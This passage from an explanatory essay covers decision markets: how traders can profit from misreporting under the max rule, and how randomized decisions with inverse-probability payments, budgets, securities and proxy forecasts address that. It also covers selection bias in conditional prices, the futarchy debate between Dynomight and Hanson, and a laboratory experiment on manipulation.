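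If A is the good developer, 80 cents is the right price and nobody trades. If B is the good one, the contract looks overpriced, since the manager is about to hire A, who has a 20% chance of success. But as soon as a trader sells, the manager switches to B and the contract is worth 80 cents, so the seller makes a small loss. Nobody trades then either, and the manager hires A. If the manager ignored small sales, traders would sell slightly less than it takes to change the decision and profit from the bad hire.

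Random choice doesn't solve the problem on its own either. In an example from Chen and Kash, the decision maker chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to their forecast chances of success, and uses a score that is strictly proper for a single forecaster under that rule. The market's forecasts are 80% and 70%. The next trader agrees with both, but her best move is to change both to 75%.

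This reduces the better action's chance of being chosen from 53% to 50%. It lowers the score she expects to pay for the previous forecast by 0.010 and her own score by only 0.005. Another trader with the same beliefs would leave the prices at 75% each, and the decision maker could no longer tell which action was better.

### Traders who look ahead and traders with a stake

Most of these calculations assume that the trader is last or acts as if she were. An earlier trader's payment depends on final forecasts that she can't yet see. Chen and Kash consider a trader who believes that the market will end up right whatever she reports. Under that belief, she can't affect which action the decision maker takes or the score she will have to pay. Any ordinary strictly proper score then gives her a reason to forecast honestly for the action she expects. But her belief that the market will end up right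 is hard to justify near the close, when the remaining traders can gain by distorting prices.

Disagreement among traders can also keep a market from staying at false prices. Suppose the prices are 80% for A and a false 81% for B, and a new trader believes the correct figures are 79% and 74%. She will want to correct at least one of the prices, depending on whom she expects the manager to hire.

*Gaming Prediction Markets* points out that forward-looking traders may not reveal all their information even in ordinary prediction markets. They can still do so eventually if the contracts meet a condition that *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) calls separability. Contracts are separable if traders agree on their value only when that value reflects everything the traders collectively know. A contract that pays $1 if two fair coins match is not separable when each of two traders has seen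 a different coin. Both value it at 50 cents, so neither trades, although together they know whether the coins match.

Such results for ordinary markets assume that the scores reward honesty in each single trade, which is not true of a decision market with the max rule. Chen and colleagues consider this property necessary for pooling information, because without it the last participant may manipulate the forecast. It may not be sufficient, since even for decision markets that have it, they could extend the results about forward-looking traders only to cases where what a trader knows about one action is independent of the others, and they left the remaining cases open.

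The results also assume that traders don't care which action the decision maker takes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if the forecast chance of rain is high enough, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. If the mayor knows exactly what the forecaster gains from each decision, she can set payments that, added to those gains, amount to a proper score. In a market, she may have to pay each trader more to get them to take part. Boutilier's problem is easier in one respect, because the mayor will see whether it rains no matter where she holds the ceremony.

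A trader's outside stake can do less harm when the other traders know about it than when they only suspect it. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* finds that if everyone is certain that a trader has one, the market can in many cases still pool all the information, because that trader makes a costly trade to win the others' trust.

*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) studies a group whose members forecast the effects of several projects and vote on which to adopt. Its mechanism makes the penalty for a false forecast large compared with what any one member stands to gain from the choice, so nobody can gain more than a little by lying. To stop members from voting for whichever project would pay them most for their forecasts, it relies on a voting rule that gives every project some chance of being adopted.

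## Choosing at random and paying by inverse probability

In 2011, Chen and Kash left open whether any way of choosing and paying could make traders in a decision market honest. Chen and colleagues found one later the same year. The decision maker chooses the action at random, giving every action some chance, and divides each score by the probability of the action chosen. If the manager had a 5% chance of hiring A and does hire A, the scores for forecasts about A are multiplied by 20. If the manager hires B, who had a 95% chance, the scores for forecasts about B are multiplied by about 1.05.

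Forecasts about an unlikely action are therefore seldom scored, but their scores are weighted heavily when they are. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant nearly always picks question 1, students will neglect question 2. But if the assistant picks question 2 one time in twenty and multiplies its mark by 20, then on average students get as much credit for it as if the assistant had graded every question.

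### Why the probabilities cancel

Suppose a trader believes table Q and reports table P. Write d(a) for the probability that the manager takes action a, and P(a) and Q(a) for the rows of the two tables that describe a. If the manager takes a and the outcome is ω, the trader receives S(P(a), ω) / d(a), where S is any strictly proper scoring rule. Her expected score is

Σₐ d(a) Σ_ω Q(a, ω) × S(P(a), ω) / d(a)

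= Σₐ Σ_ω Q(a, ω) × S(P(a), ω)

= Σₐ S(P(a), Q(a))

The first line multiplies each possible payment by the chance of receiving it. The probability d(a) is both the chance that the manager takes action a and the divisor in the payment, so it cancels. This leaves the sum of her expected scores in separate prediction markets, one for each action, all of which resolve. Each expected score is highest only when she reports honestly about that action, so her total is highest only when she reports the whole table honestly.

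A trader in a market also pays the score of the previous table, which the manager divides by d(a) too. By the same cancellation, she can't change the amount she expects to pay. This removes the incentive to misreport in Chen and Kash's example, where a trader who agreed with forecasts of 80% and 70% gained by changing both to 75%. With the quadratic score divided by the final probabilities, the same change loses her 0.01 on average.

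The probabilities cancel whatever their values are, so they can depend on her report or on trades others make after she leaves, and she doesn't need to know them when she trades. Chen and colleagues point out that the manager doesn't have to settle on a decision rule in advance. The manager can look at the final table and then pick any probabilities above zero, provided that traders trusted the manager to do so.

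### The two developers again

In the earlier hiring example, the market gave A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance, while a trader believed the chances were 70% and 80%. She could report honestly, or raise A's forecast to 70% and lower B's to 69% so that A looked better. If she is the last trader, her expected payments under the quadratic score are as follows.

| How the manager chooses and pays | Honest report | B pushed to 69% |
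|---|---|---|
| Always hires the better-looking developer, cancels the other trades | 0 | 0.020 |
| Hires the worse-looking developer 5% of the time, pays as before | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Hires the worse-looking developer 5% of the time, divides scores by the probability | 0.020 | −0.004 |

Correcting A's forecast earns her 0.02 if the manager hires A, and misstating B's loses her 0.0242 if the manager hires B. In the second row, she earns 0.05 × 0.02 if she is honest. If she lies, A becomes the likely hire, and she earns 0.95 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.0242. In the third row, both forecasts count in full whatever she reports, so she earns 0.02 if she is honest and 0.02 − 0.0242 if she lies.

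The second row shows why a small random chance does little by itself. The trader still has almost the same reason to lie, because her one useful correction hardly ever counts unless she gets A hired. Without the division, the trader can profit from some lie in this example unless the manager hires the worse-looking developer at least 38% of the time. If she thought the two developers were nearly equal, a tiny misstatement would be enough to switch them, and the required chance would be close to 50%, where the manager is tossing a coin and ignoring the forecasts.

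### Why every action needs some chance

Dividing by an action's probability is impossible if that probability is zero. Chen and colleagues proved that no other payment formula can give forecasters in a market a strict incentive to be honest when the decision rule gives some action zero probability.

Suppose the manager never hires A under some final table, and the market will end at that table whatever either of two traders reports, perhaps because later traders will move it there. The two traders agree about B, but one gives A a 70% chance of finishing on time and the other gives A a 60% chance. The manager will hire B, and the traders agree about how B will do, so any report has the same expected payment for both of them. A report that is best for one is therefore also best for the other. The market is then not strictly proper, because strict properness would require each trader's own table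 to be her only best report, and the two tables differ.

The argument holds for any formula, even one that uses the whole table and all the probabilities. It rules out the max rule and any random rule that sometimes excludes an action. Together with the construction above, it implies that a decision rule can be part of a strictly proper decision market if and only if it has full support, meaning that every action has a chance above zero whatever the traders report.

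Chen and colleagues also describe all the payment formulas that work. They require a trader's expected score to be the same whatever the final probabilities are, and they show that this loses nothing, because any market that makes honesty strictly best can be rewritten in this form without changing anyone's expected payment. The formula is then strictly proper if and only if the rule has full support and there is a strictly convex function G of the whole table with

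S(d, a, P, ω) = G(P) − G′(P):P + G′(P)(a, ω) / d(a)

The colon means multiplying the matching entries of two tables and adding the results. This formula differs from the one for ordinary scoring rules in that it uses a table instead of a single distribution and divides the last term, the only one that depends on what happened, by the probability of the action. When we average over the trader's belief Q, the action probabilities cancel again and leave G(P) + G′(P):(Q − P), so honesty is best for the same reason as under an ordinary scoring rule.

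In the simplest case, the manager scores each row separately and divides the score by d(a), and G is the sum of the ordinary convex functions for the individual rows. The formula also allows other ways to spread the payments. For example, the quadratic score includes a charge for concentrated forecasts, and the manager can base that charge on the average over all the developers instead of on the developer hired. A trader's expected payment is the same under both versions.

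### The exception for a lone forecaster

The proof requires a final table that the trader can't control. A lone forecaster always controls the final table, so a few rules without full support are possible in that case.

One rule, from Chen and Kash's market example, hires each developer with a probability proportional to the reported chance of success, so it never hires a developer reported at 0%. If the forecaster reports chances x for A and y for B, the manager pays her 2(x + y) − (x² + y²) if the project is on time and −(x² + y²) if it is late, whichever developer is hired. An honest forecaster expects to receive the sum of the squares of the two true chances. If she believes that A has a 1% chance and B an 80% chance, she expects 0.6401 from reporting honestly and 0.6400 from reporting 0% for A, so she has a very small incentive not to exclude A falsely.

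The convex function G must be flat in the direction of an action's forecast wherever that action has zero probability of being chosen. A strictly convex function can be flat in this way only at exceptional points. Chen and colleagues prove that there are tables giving every action a positive probability arbitrarily close to any table that excludes an action. They doubt that the exception has much practical use.

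The proportional rule has the advantage of keeping payments between −2 and 2 when there are two developers. The reported chance of success shrinks as fast as the probability of being hired, so nothing has to be multiplied by a huge number. But the rule often hires the developer with the lower forecast. With forecasts of 70% for A and 80% for the other developer, it hires A 47% of the time.

### The price of taking bad actions

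A manager who hires the worse-looking developer 5% of the time loses little if the two developers have similar chances of finishing the project on time. If those chances are 70% and 80%, the project's overall chance falls from 80% to 79.5%. If they are 98% and 1%, it falls from 98% to about 93%.

The loss also grows with the number of options, because each must have some chance of being chosen. With 51 candidates and a 1% chance for each of the 50 who look worse, the manager passes over the best-looking one half the time. Managers can remove unacceptable candidates before asking for forecasts, but everyone left on the list must have some chance of getting the job. But random hires also help to show whether hiring someone causes the good results that traders associate with it.

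Making the chances smaller reduces these losses, but it makes the payments more extreme. If A has a 5% chance of being hired, the honest trader who moved A from 60% to 70% has a 95% chance of receiving nothing, a 3.5% chance of gaining 2.8 points and a 1.5% chance of losing 5.2 points. At $500 a point, she expects to make $10 and might have to pay $2,600. If the manager lowers A's chance to 0.5%, she still expects to make $10 but might have to pay $26,000.

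The theory assumes she cares only about the $10. This was already a simplification for an ordinary scoring rule, and I think few real traders would accept these terms. Paying fewer dollars per point would make the possible loss bearable but shrink the expected gain in the same proportion.

### How large a budget the manager needs

The manager's own risk grows in the same way. Because traders' expected payments don't depend on the probabilities, the manager does best by giving the best-looking action as much probability as the budget allows. Chen and colleagues turn this into a formula. For each action, the manager finds the most by which the final forecast could outscore the opening one, before any division, and divides it by the budget b:

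minimum chance of a = max over ω of [S(final forecast for a, ω) − S(opening forecast for a, ω)] / b

When an action has exactly this chance of being chosen, the largest payment for it is b. If the minimum chances add up to more than 1, the budget is too small for any decision rule. Otherwise the manager gives each action its minimum chance and adds the remaining probability to the action that looks best.

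Suppose the market opens at 50% for both developers and closes at 70% for A and 80% for B. Before dividing by the hiring probabilities, the manager would owe at most 0.32 points for A's forecasts and 0.42 for B's, in each case if the project is on time. With a budget of $5,000, or 10 points, the manager must hire A with probability at least 3.2% and B with probability at least 4.2%. The manager chooses the minimum for A and hires B with probability 96.8%. If the final forecasts are right, the manager expects to pay traders $130, but has to keep $5,000 ready in case the draw picks A and A finishes on time. Hiring A only a tenth as often would require a reserve of $50,000. With a budget below $370, the two minimum probabilities would add up to more than 100%, so no choice of probabilities would work.

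The formula gives no chance to an action whose forecast ends exactly where it started, so the manager has to add a small minimum chance for such actions. A fixed minimum for every action would also protect traders from very large debts. Suppose one trader raises A from 50% to 90% and another brings it back to 50.1%. The manager's net payment for A is then tiny, so the formula gives A a chance of only about 1 in 5,000. If the manager does hire A and the project is on time, the second trader owes about $1.2 million, nearly all of which goes to the first trader. The manager stays within budget only if the second trader can pay.

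Chen and colleagues say that the manager's worst-case loss is unbounded under any rule that can bring an action's chance arbitrarily close to zero. Their budget formula is an exception, because under it the chance approaches zero only as the payment does. The loss grows without limit if an action's chance shrinks toward zero while its forecast stays a fixed distance from its opening value. A manager who wants to imitate the max rule closely faces this problem.

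### Whether anyone would keep the promise

The manager also has to follow the draw. If the result is A, the manager would be tempted to hire B instead, knowing that B looks better and that hiring A may trigger very large payments. Chen and colleagues call the required commitment "simply not credible behavior".

Traders' doubts about whether the manager will honour the random draw are enough to restore the incentive to lie. If the trader in the hiring example is sure that the manager will ignore any draw that picks the worse-looking developer, honesty earns her nothing and pushing B to 69% earns her 0.021. Her incentives are then the same as under the max rule, with slightly larger payments. If she is unsure, lying is more profitable when she thinks the chance that the manager will honour such a draw is below about 46%.

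A public draw would let traders check that the manager used the announced probabilities, but it wouldn't force the manager to act on the result. A company that makes hundreds of small decisions could build a record of honouring its draws. It couldn't do this for a single large decision, such as whether to replace a chief executive, where taking the wrong action does the most harm.

### Selling contracts that pay more for unlikely actions

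Traders usually prefer buying contracts to submitting tables of probabilities. Chen and colleagues expected this to be awkward in a decision market, since the contracts would need variable payouts or large upfront costs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) uses variable payouts. If the manager takes an action that had probability d of being chosen, each winning contract on that action pays 1/d dollars instead of $1. All other contracts pay nothing, and traders get no refund for contracts on actions not taken.

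Suppose the manager has a 5% chance of hiring A, and a 60-cent contract pays $20 if A is hired and finishes on time. A trader who gives A a 70% chance of finishing on time values the contract at 0.05 × 0.7 × $20, or 70 cents, so she buys. The 5% cancels, as it did with scores, because the payout is $1 divided by 5%. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a trader's expected payment is the same as in the corresponding market with scoring rules, and that 1/d is the only fixed payout for each action that achieves this for every trade.

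The risks fall differently, however. A trader who only buys contracts can never lose more than she paid for them, so the manager doesn't have to worry about collecting debts. In Wang and Pfeiffer's numerical example, which uses the logarithmic score, both actions start at 50%. A trader buys two contracts that raise the chance of success for one action to 88%, and one contract that lowers it for the other to 27%. If the manager takes the better-looking action with probability 95%, the largest possible losses are:

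| | Trader's largest loss | Manager's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | $12.40 | $7.60 |
| Contracts | $2.05 | $17.95 |

With contracts, the manager can't cap the loss in advance. A trader can buy one "on time" contract and one "late" contract on A for a total of $1. This leaves the prices unchanged, and one of the two contracts is sure to win if the manager hires A. If A's chance of being hired is 5%, the winning contract pays $20. The trader can buy as many of these pairs as she likes.

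Wang and Pfeiffer show that the manager can shift this risk to traders by having them sell contracts instead of buying them. The trader in the example would sell two contracts on the first action failing and one on the second succeeding, which moves the forecasts to the same values. The manager pays her about 95 cents at the start and can't lose more than that. But she owes $20 if the manager takes the second action and it succeeds.

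An outside insurer could take over the risk by selling the lottery tickets to the manager. Wang and Pfeiffer expect the insurer to want a fee, and suggest that a manager might gladly pay the fee to choose bad actions less often. The insurer would still need enough money to cover the rare large payment.

### Training forecasters under a random rule

The incentive also works on programs that learn by trial and error. In their 2022 simulations with two urns, Wang and Pfeiffer tested a decision maker who opened the better-looking urn 90% of the time and the other 10%, and who divided the logarithmic score by the probability of opening the urn that was opened. The simulations used 3 to 15 forecasting programs, each of which drew one ball, received the previous program's report, and passed on a new one.

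The final reports came very close to the probabilities that someone who had seen all the balls would calculate. They were about as accurate as the reports of a single program that received all the balls. The single program took longer to train when it received more balls, but the group's training time didn't depend on the group's size. The decision maker found good urns less often than an ideal calculation would have, and Wang and Pfeiffer attribute the gap to the 10% of choices that went to the worse-looking urn.

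They also trained three programs under the max rule. The first learned to overstate the chance for both urns, but the other two corrected it, so the final report was still quite accurate. The first program earned far more than the others, whereas under the random rule all three earned similar amounts.

The first program has reason to exaggerate under the max rule, because the decision maker opens an urn only if it still looks best after the later programs have added their information. The opened urns, which are the only ones scored, are therefore better on average than the first program's own ball suggests, so a higher forecast fits them better. Dividing the score by the probability of opening the urn removes this bias, because forecasts that later reports make less likely to count get correspondingly more weight.

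The simulations don't test how people would respond to rare, very large payments. The programs adjusted to their average score over many rounds, much as the theory's risk-neutral forecasters would, but a person who trades in one market on one decision has no such average to rely on.

### Forecasting something that always resolves

The manager could avoid choosing at random by paying for forecasts of a proxy, an observation that the manager will have whichever action they take. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose this in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. In the hiring case, the manager might privately give one of the developers a test and ask traders to forecast the result. The manager scores the forecasts against the test result, combines the forecasts with that result, and always hires the developer who looks better. The hiring decision can't affect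 traders' payments, so they gain nothing by steering it.

Wang and Pfeiffer reuse their urns, in which two-thirds of the balls are red if the urn is good and one-third if it is bad. The manager and each forecaster draw a ball. Suppose an urn is equally likely to be good or bad, and a forecaster draws a red ball from it. The urn now has a 2/3 chance of being good, so a ball the manager draws from it has a 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 chance of being red, and the honest forecast is 56%. The paper's worked example gives 67%, which is the chance that the urn is good. A manager who knows the proportions can calculate the 67% from the 56%.

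The weaker link between the forecast and the urn also weakens the incentive. The forecaster expects to gain 0.006 points under the quadratic score by moving the forecast from 50% to 56%, compared with 0.056 points by moving a forecast about the urn itself from 50% to 67%. The manager would have to pay nine times as much per point to give her the same expected gain.

Some randomness remains, but it doesn't harm the decision. The manager has a ball from only one urn and can score only the forecasts about that urn. If forecasters knew in advance which urn it was, they would have no reason to be careful about the other. In the hiring case, the manager would have to keep secret which developer took the test. Testing a randomly chosen developer does much less harm than hiring one.

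A condition that is harder to meet is that the proxy must reflect everything useful the forecasters know. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that the manager's signal and the forecasters' signals are independent once the quality of the action is fixed. If the test favours quick talkers, traders will be paid to predict who talks quickly. A trader who knows that A is about to accept another job has no reason to include this in her forecast, because it won't affect the test result. Random choice with inverse-probability payments avoids both problems because it scores forecasts against the outcome the manager cares about.

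Wang and Pfeiffer simulated this design with three forecasting programs and a decision maker, all of which learned over repeated rounds. After about five million rounds, the decision maker found good urns as often as a calculation that used all the balls. The decision maker had to learn how to interpret the forecasts from the results of its choices, so the simulation doesn't show that the method would work for a decision that comes up only once.

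For a manager with no signal, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest two ways to get one. The manager can offer one forecaster a share of the profit for revealing what they know, then score the others against that signal. This adviser can't take part in the forecasting or collude with those who do. The manager can also ask two forecasters for their signals and pay them when they agree, with a penalty based on earlier tasks to stop them from always giving the same answer. Each does best by telling the truth if the other does, and the manager never has to wait for the project to finish. But if the two coordinate their answers, they can defeat the scheme, and the manager would then score everyone else against a false signal.

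## Why conditional prices can mislead about causes, and how decision markets have done in practice

Conditional prices can mislead readers even when every trader is honest and too small to affect the decision. If the sponsor cancels trades on the actions not taken, a contract on an action is worth the expected outcome in the cases where the decision maker takes that action. Those cases may be unusual. When the decision maker acts on something the traders don't know, the choice reveals information about it, and the price reflects that information as well as the effect of the action.

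### A chief executive who looks worth keeping

Suppose a firm is equally likely to be in a good or bad state. The board knows which, but traders don't. The table shows what a share will be worth in each case and what honest traders would pay for contracts on its value under two ways of deciding.

| | Good state | Bad state | Price if the board dismisses only in the bad state | Price if a coin toss decides |
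|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the chief executive | 100 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Dismiss the chief executive | 110 | 70 | 70 | 90 |

Dismissing the executive adds 10 to the firm's value in both states. But if the board dismisses only in the bad state, a contract on dismissal counts only when the firm is in trouble, so a trader will pay no more than 70 for it. A contract on keeping the executive counts only when the firm is doing well, so she will pay 100. A shareholder who compared the two prices would conclude that dismissal lowers the firm's value by 30. If a coin toss decided instead, each contract would count equally often in both states, and the prices would differ by 10, the true effect of dismissal.

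A share is worth 85 on average when the board follows its usual practice. If shareholders treated the prices as advice and made the board keep the executive in both states, the average would fall from 85 to 80. If the board instead dismissed the executive in both states, the average would rise from 85 to 90.

The board doesn't have to be very well informed for this to happen. If it judges the state correctly with probability r and dismisses whenever it thinks the state is bad, the price is 60 + 40r for keeping and 110 − 40r for dismissal. Keeping looks better when r is above 62.5%.

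The board in this example makes a mistake whenever it keeps the executive, but prices can mislead even when the board always chooses correctly. Hanson describes such a case in *Decision Selection Bias*. A simple version has two equally likely states. In one, keeping the executive is worth 100 and dismissal 90, so the board keeps. In the other, keeping is worth 40 and dismissal 80, so the board dismisses. The price conditional on keeping is therefore 100 and the price conditional on dismissal is 80, although keeping is worth 70 on average over both states and dismissal 85. The board loses nothing because it knows more than the market does, but the prices mislead anyone who has to decide without the board's knowledge. Hanson built his case to be as bad as possible, and after trying other relationships between the two values, he judges such reversals to be rare.

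### Dynomight's case against futarchy

Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by decision markets. Its most persistent critic on this point is the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) compared conditional prices to observational studies, in which people who take a vitamin may be healthier for unrelated reasons. One example was a real market, played for points, on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat during 2022. The implied chance was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. This threefold difference may not be the effect of the no-fly zone, because traders didn't know how aggressive NATO's leaders were. A declaration would have shown them to be aggressive, and aggressive leaders might also have raised the risk in other ways, such as by sending tanks.

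Causation can also run backwards, since a falling share price can get a chief executive fired. The usual remedy is to have traders bet on the share price two years from now, given a dismissal within the next month. This addresses reverse causation but not hidden motives. If traders have heard that a new owner hates the chief executive and wants to ruin the company, a dismissal would confirm the rumour, so the market's price given dismissal would be low however bad the executive was.

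*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) had already made the general argument, using the example of an election in which a society follows the market to the wrong choice. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that the problem remains even under the obvious remedy, which is to let the prices decide so that the decision maker's private motives and knowledge can't affect the choice.

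The argument uses two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B gives the same result on every flip, and traders think there is a 59% chance that the result is heads. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds the bets on the other coin. A trader should be willing to pay more for B, even though A is more likely to land heads. If other people find out that B always lands heads, they will bid up its price, the organiser will flip it, and the trader will win. If they find out that it always lands tails, they will sell, the organiser will flip A instead, and the trader will get her money back.

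Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment on Manifold, a play-money market site, and revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. Before the announcement, traders priced B far above A, and these early prices were badly misleading as forecasts. By the close, the better coin had the higher price, so the max rule, applied then, picked correctly.

Dynomight then changed the set-up so that the error could last until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, closes the market at once on a 1, and reveals coin B's nature on a 2. The close and the revelation are equally likely to come first. If the close comes first, the organiser flips B, the worse coin, because it has the higher price. If the revelation comes first, the organiser flips B only if it always lands heads. A contract on B therefore counts with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795 and wins with probability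 0.59, so its fair price is 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents.

This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but with the same draws, B would still have the higher price as long as its chance of heads was above about 43%.

The essay also contains a proof that if the organiser refunds all bets on a coin whenever its final price is below some threshold, no payout formula can make traders always bid their true estimate of the coin's chance of heads. The proof works much like Chen and colleagues' proof about decision rules that give some action zero probability. Neither proof covers an organiser who sometimes flips the coin regardless of its price.

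### Hanson's replies, and when each side is right

In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both coin markets give biased prices. He says the bias arises when traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then decides based on that information. To avoid this sequence, he advises having the decision maker announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand and letting people with access to the decision maker's information trade. He dates his first talk on the problem to October 1999.

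If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would split it into many small ones. Each day the market would price three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. A bet on B would then count only if the organiser flipped B that day, so later news couldn't protect the bettor, and B would be worth 59 cents and A 60. Waiting would be worth about 84 cents if the organiser could wait until the revelation, because the organiser would then flip B if it always lands heads and A otherwise.

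So8res, commenting on Dynomight's essay, made a related point about the trader whose purchase moves B into the lead. She caused the change herself, so she can't treat it as a sign that somebody else has discovered a good coin. If she still thinks B has a 59% chance, she should sell at any price above 59 cents. This is right if no news can arrive after her trade. In the version with the daily draw, news can still arrive, and she breaks even buying at 74 cents, even though she knows the market may close right after her purchase.

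Dynomight is therefore right about markets whose prices only inform a decision maker who knows more than the traders, and about markets where the decision may wait for further news. Most real proposals fall into these groups, including markets on whether a government will adopt a policy or a board will dismiss its chief executive. Hanson is right in the narrower case where prices determine the decision at a known time and nobody involved in the decision has information that isn't reflected in the prices.

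Letting insiders trade is not enough to produce that narrower case. Suppose the directors in the chief executive example may trade but still dismiss the chief executive only in the bad state. In the good state, a director knows that the dismissal price of 70 should be 110, but buying gains her nothing because the board won't dismiss and the sponsor will cancel the trade. The price of keeping is already correct at 100, so she can't profit from that contract either. In the bad state, the dismissal price is correct, and the sponsor will cancel any trade on the mispriced contract for keeping. The prices will reflect her knowledge only if the board also agrees to follow them.

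But if a board follows the prices, traders have a reason to manipulate them. The advice about timing also conflicts. A known closing time removes selection bias but helps a manipulator who wants to trade last. A random closing time makes it harder to trade last, but it recreates the conditions of Dynomight's second coin market.

### Evidential decision theory

Caspar Oesterheld put the issue in terms of decision theory in a 2017 post, *Futarchy implements evidential decision theory*. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, while causal decision theory recommends the action that would bring about the best outcome, regardless of what the choice reveals about facts it can't change.

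Newcomb's problem is the standard case that divides evidential and causal decision theorists. A very accurate predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the chooser to also take an open box containing $1,000. If a decision market makes the choice, a contract on the winnings is worth nearly $1 million given that the market takes only the closed box, and little more than $1,000 given that it takes both. Following these prices means taking only the closed box, as evidential decision theory recommends. Causal decision theorists object that the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

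Announcing the time of the decision or letting insiders trade wouldn't change these prices, because they result from the predictor foreseeing what the market would do, not from anyone hiding information from the market. Whether the result is a fault depends on which theory is correct.

The chief executive example doesn't depend on that dispute. A board that knows the firm is in the good state compares 100 with 110, and under both theories it should dismiss the chief executive. The prices are misleading because the traders lack the board's information, and an evidential decision theorist has as much reason as anyone to correct for that.

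### What random choice has to do for each fault

Randomizing the decision can remove both the distortion in prices and the incentive to lie, but each requires different conditions. Prices show causal effects only if the choice is unrelated to hidden facts in the cases that count. Traders have reason to be honest only if every action has some chance of being taken whatever they report, and their reports don't affect how much they expect to be paid for forecasts about each action.

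Dynomight's 2022 essay proposes that the decision maker roll a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, she refunds all bets and chooses however she likes, which can include following the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and she tosses a coin to choose the action. Hanson had suggested the same approach with two dice, where only a double one leads to a coin toss. In the chief executive example, traders would price keeping at 80 and dismissal at 90, because their bets would count only when the board's knowledge played no part in the decision. They would also have no reason to lie, since their reports can't affect the die or the coin. But a bet on either action counts only one time in 40, so the stakes must be large to attract traders.

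Hanson's less disruptive suggestion is to reject at random about 5% of the changes that the market or the board would otherwise adopt. Refusing a good change is usually less alarming than making a bad one. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be limited to the random rejections, and in this example they would. If the board dismisses only in the bad state and a random draw blocks 5% of dismissals, the executive stays in all of the good cases and 5% of the bad ones, so the price of keeping falls only from 100 to about 98. If bets on keeping count only when the draw has blocked a dismissal, the price is 60. Comparing that with 70 for dismissal correctly favors dismissal in the bad state, but traders still can't learn how dismissal would work in the good state, because the board never dismisses then.

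Paying by inverse probability can correct both faults at once. Suppose the board sees the firm's state, then dismisses with probability 95% if it is bad and 5% if it is good. If the board divides the payout on winning contracts by the probability of the decision it made, rare cases count for more and the prices return to 80 and 90. This works only if the board uses the actual probability. If it divides by 50%, the average chance of dismissal as outsiders see it, the prices are 98 and 72.

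Sometimes an event outside anyone's control randomises the decision. Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the vote is very close, so that chance almost entirely decides the winner. Dynomight objects that a close result can have effects of its own. If one candidate would respond to a narrow defeat by encouraging riots, market prices would make the other candidate look responsible for the unrest.

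A board can avoid selection bias without randomizing its decision if it knows nothing more than the traders and acts at an announced time, because its choice then reveals no information they lack. But traders can still gain by misreporting their beliefs if the board always takes the action with the better forecast.

### A laboratory test of manipulation

The theory in the earlier sections describes what a calculating trader would do. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports an experiment that tested whether people behave this way. The researchers believed it was the first to isolate the effect of cancelled trades. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and dropped nearly half of the candidates for failing a test on the rules.

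Each round had two urns of 100 balls, with either 32 or 68 black balls in each. A computer would draw one ball from one urn, and the goal was to draw a black ball. Participants were told exactly what was in each urn and traded in two markets run by an automated market maker with the logarithmic score. They played eight rounds for about $2.50 in all. The researchers displayed the expected payout in each market, which made the profitable lies easy to see. On average, manipulation paid five times as much as honesty.

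In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone under one of four rules. Only the rule that drew from both urns scored every forecast. The other three drew from a single urn and cancelled the trades on the other:

| How the computer chose | Worse urn ended with the higher price | Computer drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 17.4% | – |
| Tossed a coin | 18.9% | 50.0% |
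| Favoured the higher price, with some randomness | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always took the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Some people did manipulate prices. In rounds where a lie was profitable, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 33 points when the computer drew from both urns and about 6 points higher under the last two rules. The other rounds showed no significant difference. Manipulation had a small effect on decisions compared with ordinary error. Even people who knew the contents of both urns and had no reason to lie left the worse urn with the higher price more than one time in six.

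Teschner and colleagues conclude that random choice doesn't reduce manipulation and leads to worse decisions. The table clearly shows the worse decisions. The finding on manipulation is less damaging to the theory than they suggest, because none of their laboratory experiments tested inverse-probability payment. They don't describe dividing payments by the probability with which the urn was chosen, and without that division a moderately random rule leaves much of the incentive to lie in place. Their result is roughly what the theory predicts for the rule they used.

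The second experiment put two people in each market, with a time limit, and compared the coin toss (92 participants) with the rule of always taking the higher price (94 participants). In rounds where manipulation could be profitable, the estimated difference in pricing error was −0.6 points, and Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation. But the standard error was 5 points, so the data are also compatible with an increase of about 9 points, which is larger than the effect they found with one trader. The experiment was therefore too small to show that a second trader eliminates manipulation, though a second trader may well make it riskier by restoring a price that the first has pushed down.

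Participants in either experiment also couldn't learn much about manipulation from eight rounds at these stakes. Teschner and colleagues mention a commercial exchange that didn't run decision markets, but where manipulation was profitable and traders learned it quickly. The exchange awarded monthly prizes according to prices at a deadline. In the first month, traders manipulated prices just before the deadline, and the exchange switched to closing at a random time.

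The urn experiment doesn't test selection bias, because traders had all the available information and the computer had no private information that its choice could reveal.

### The Optimism grants contest

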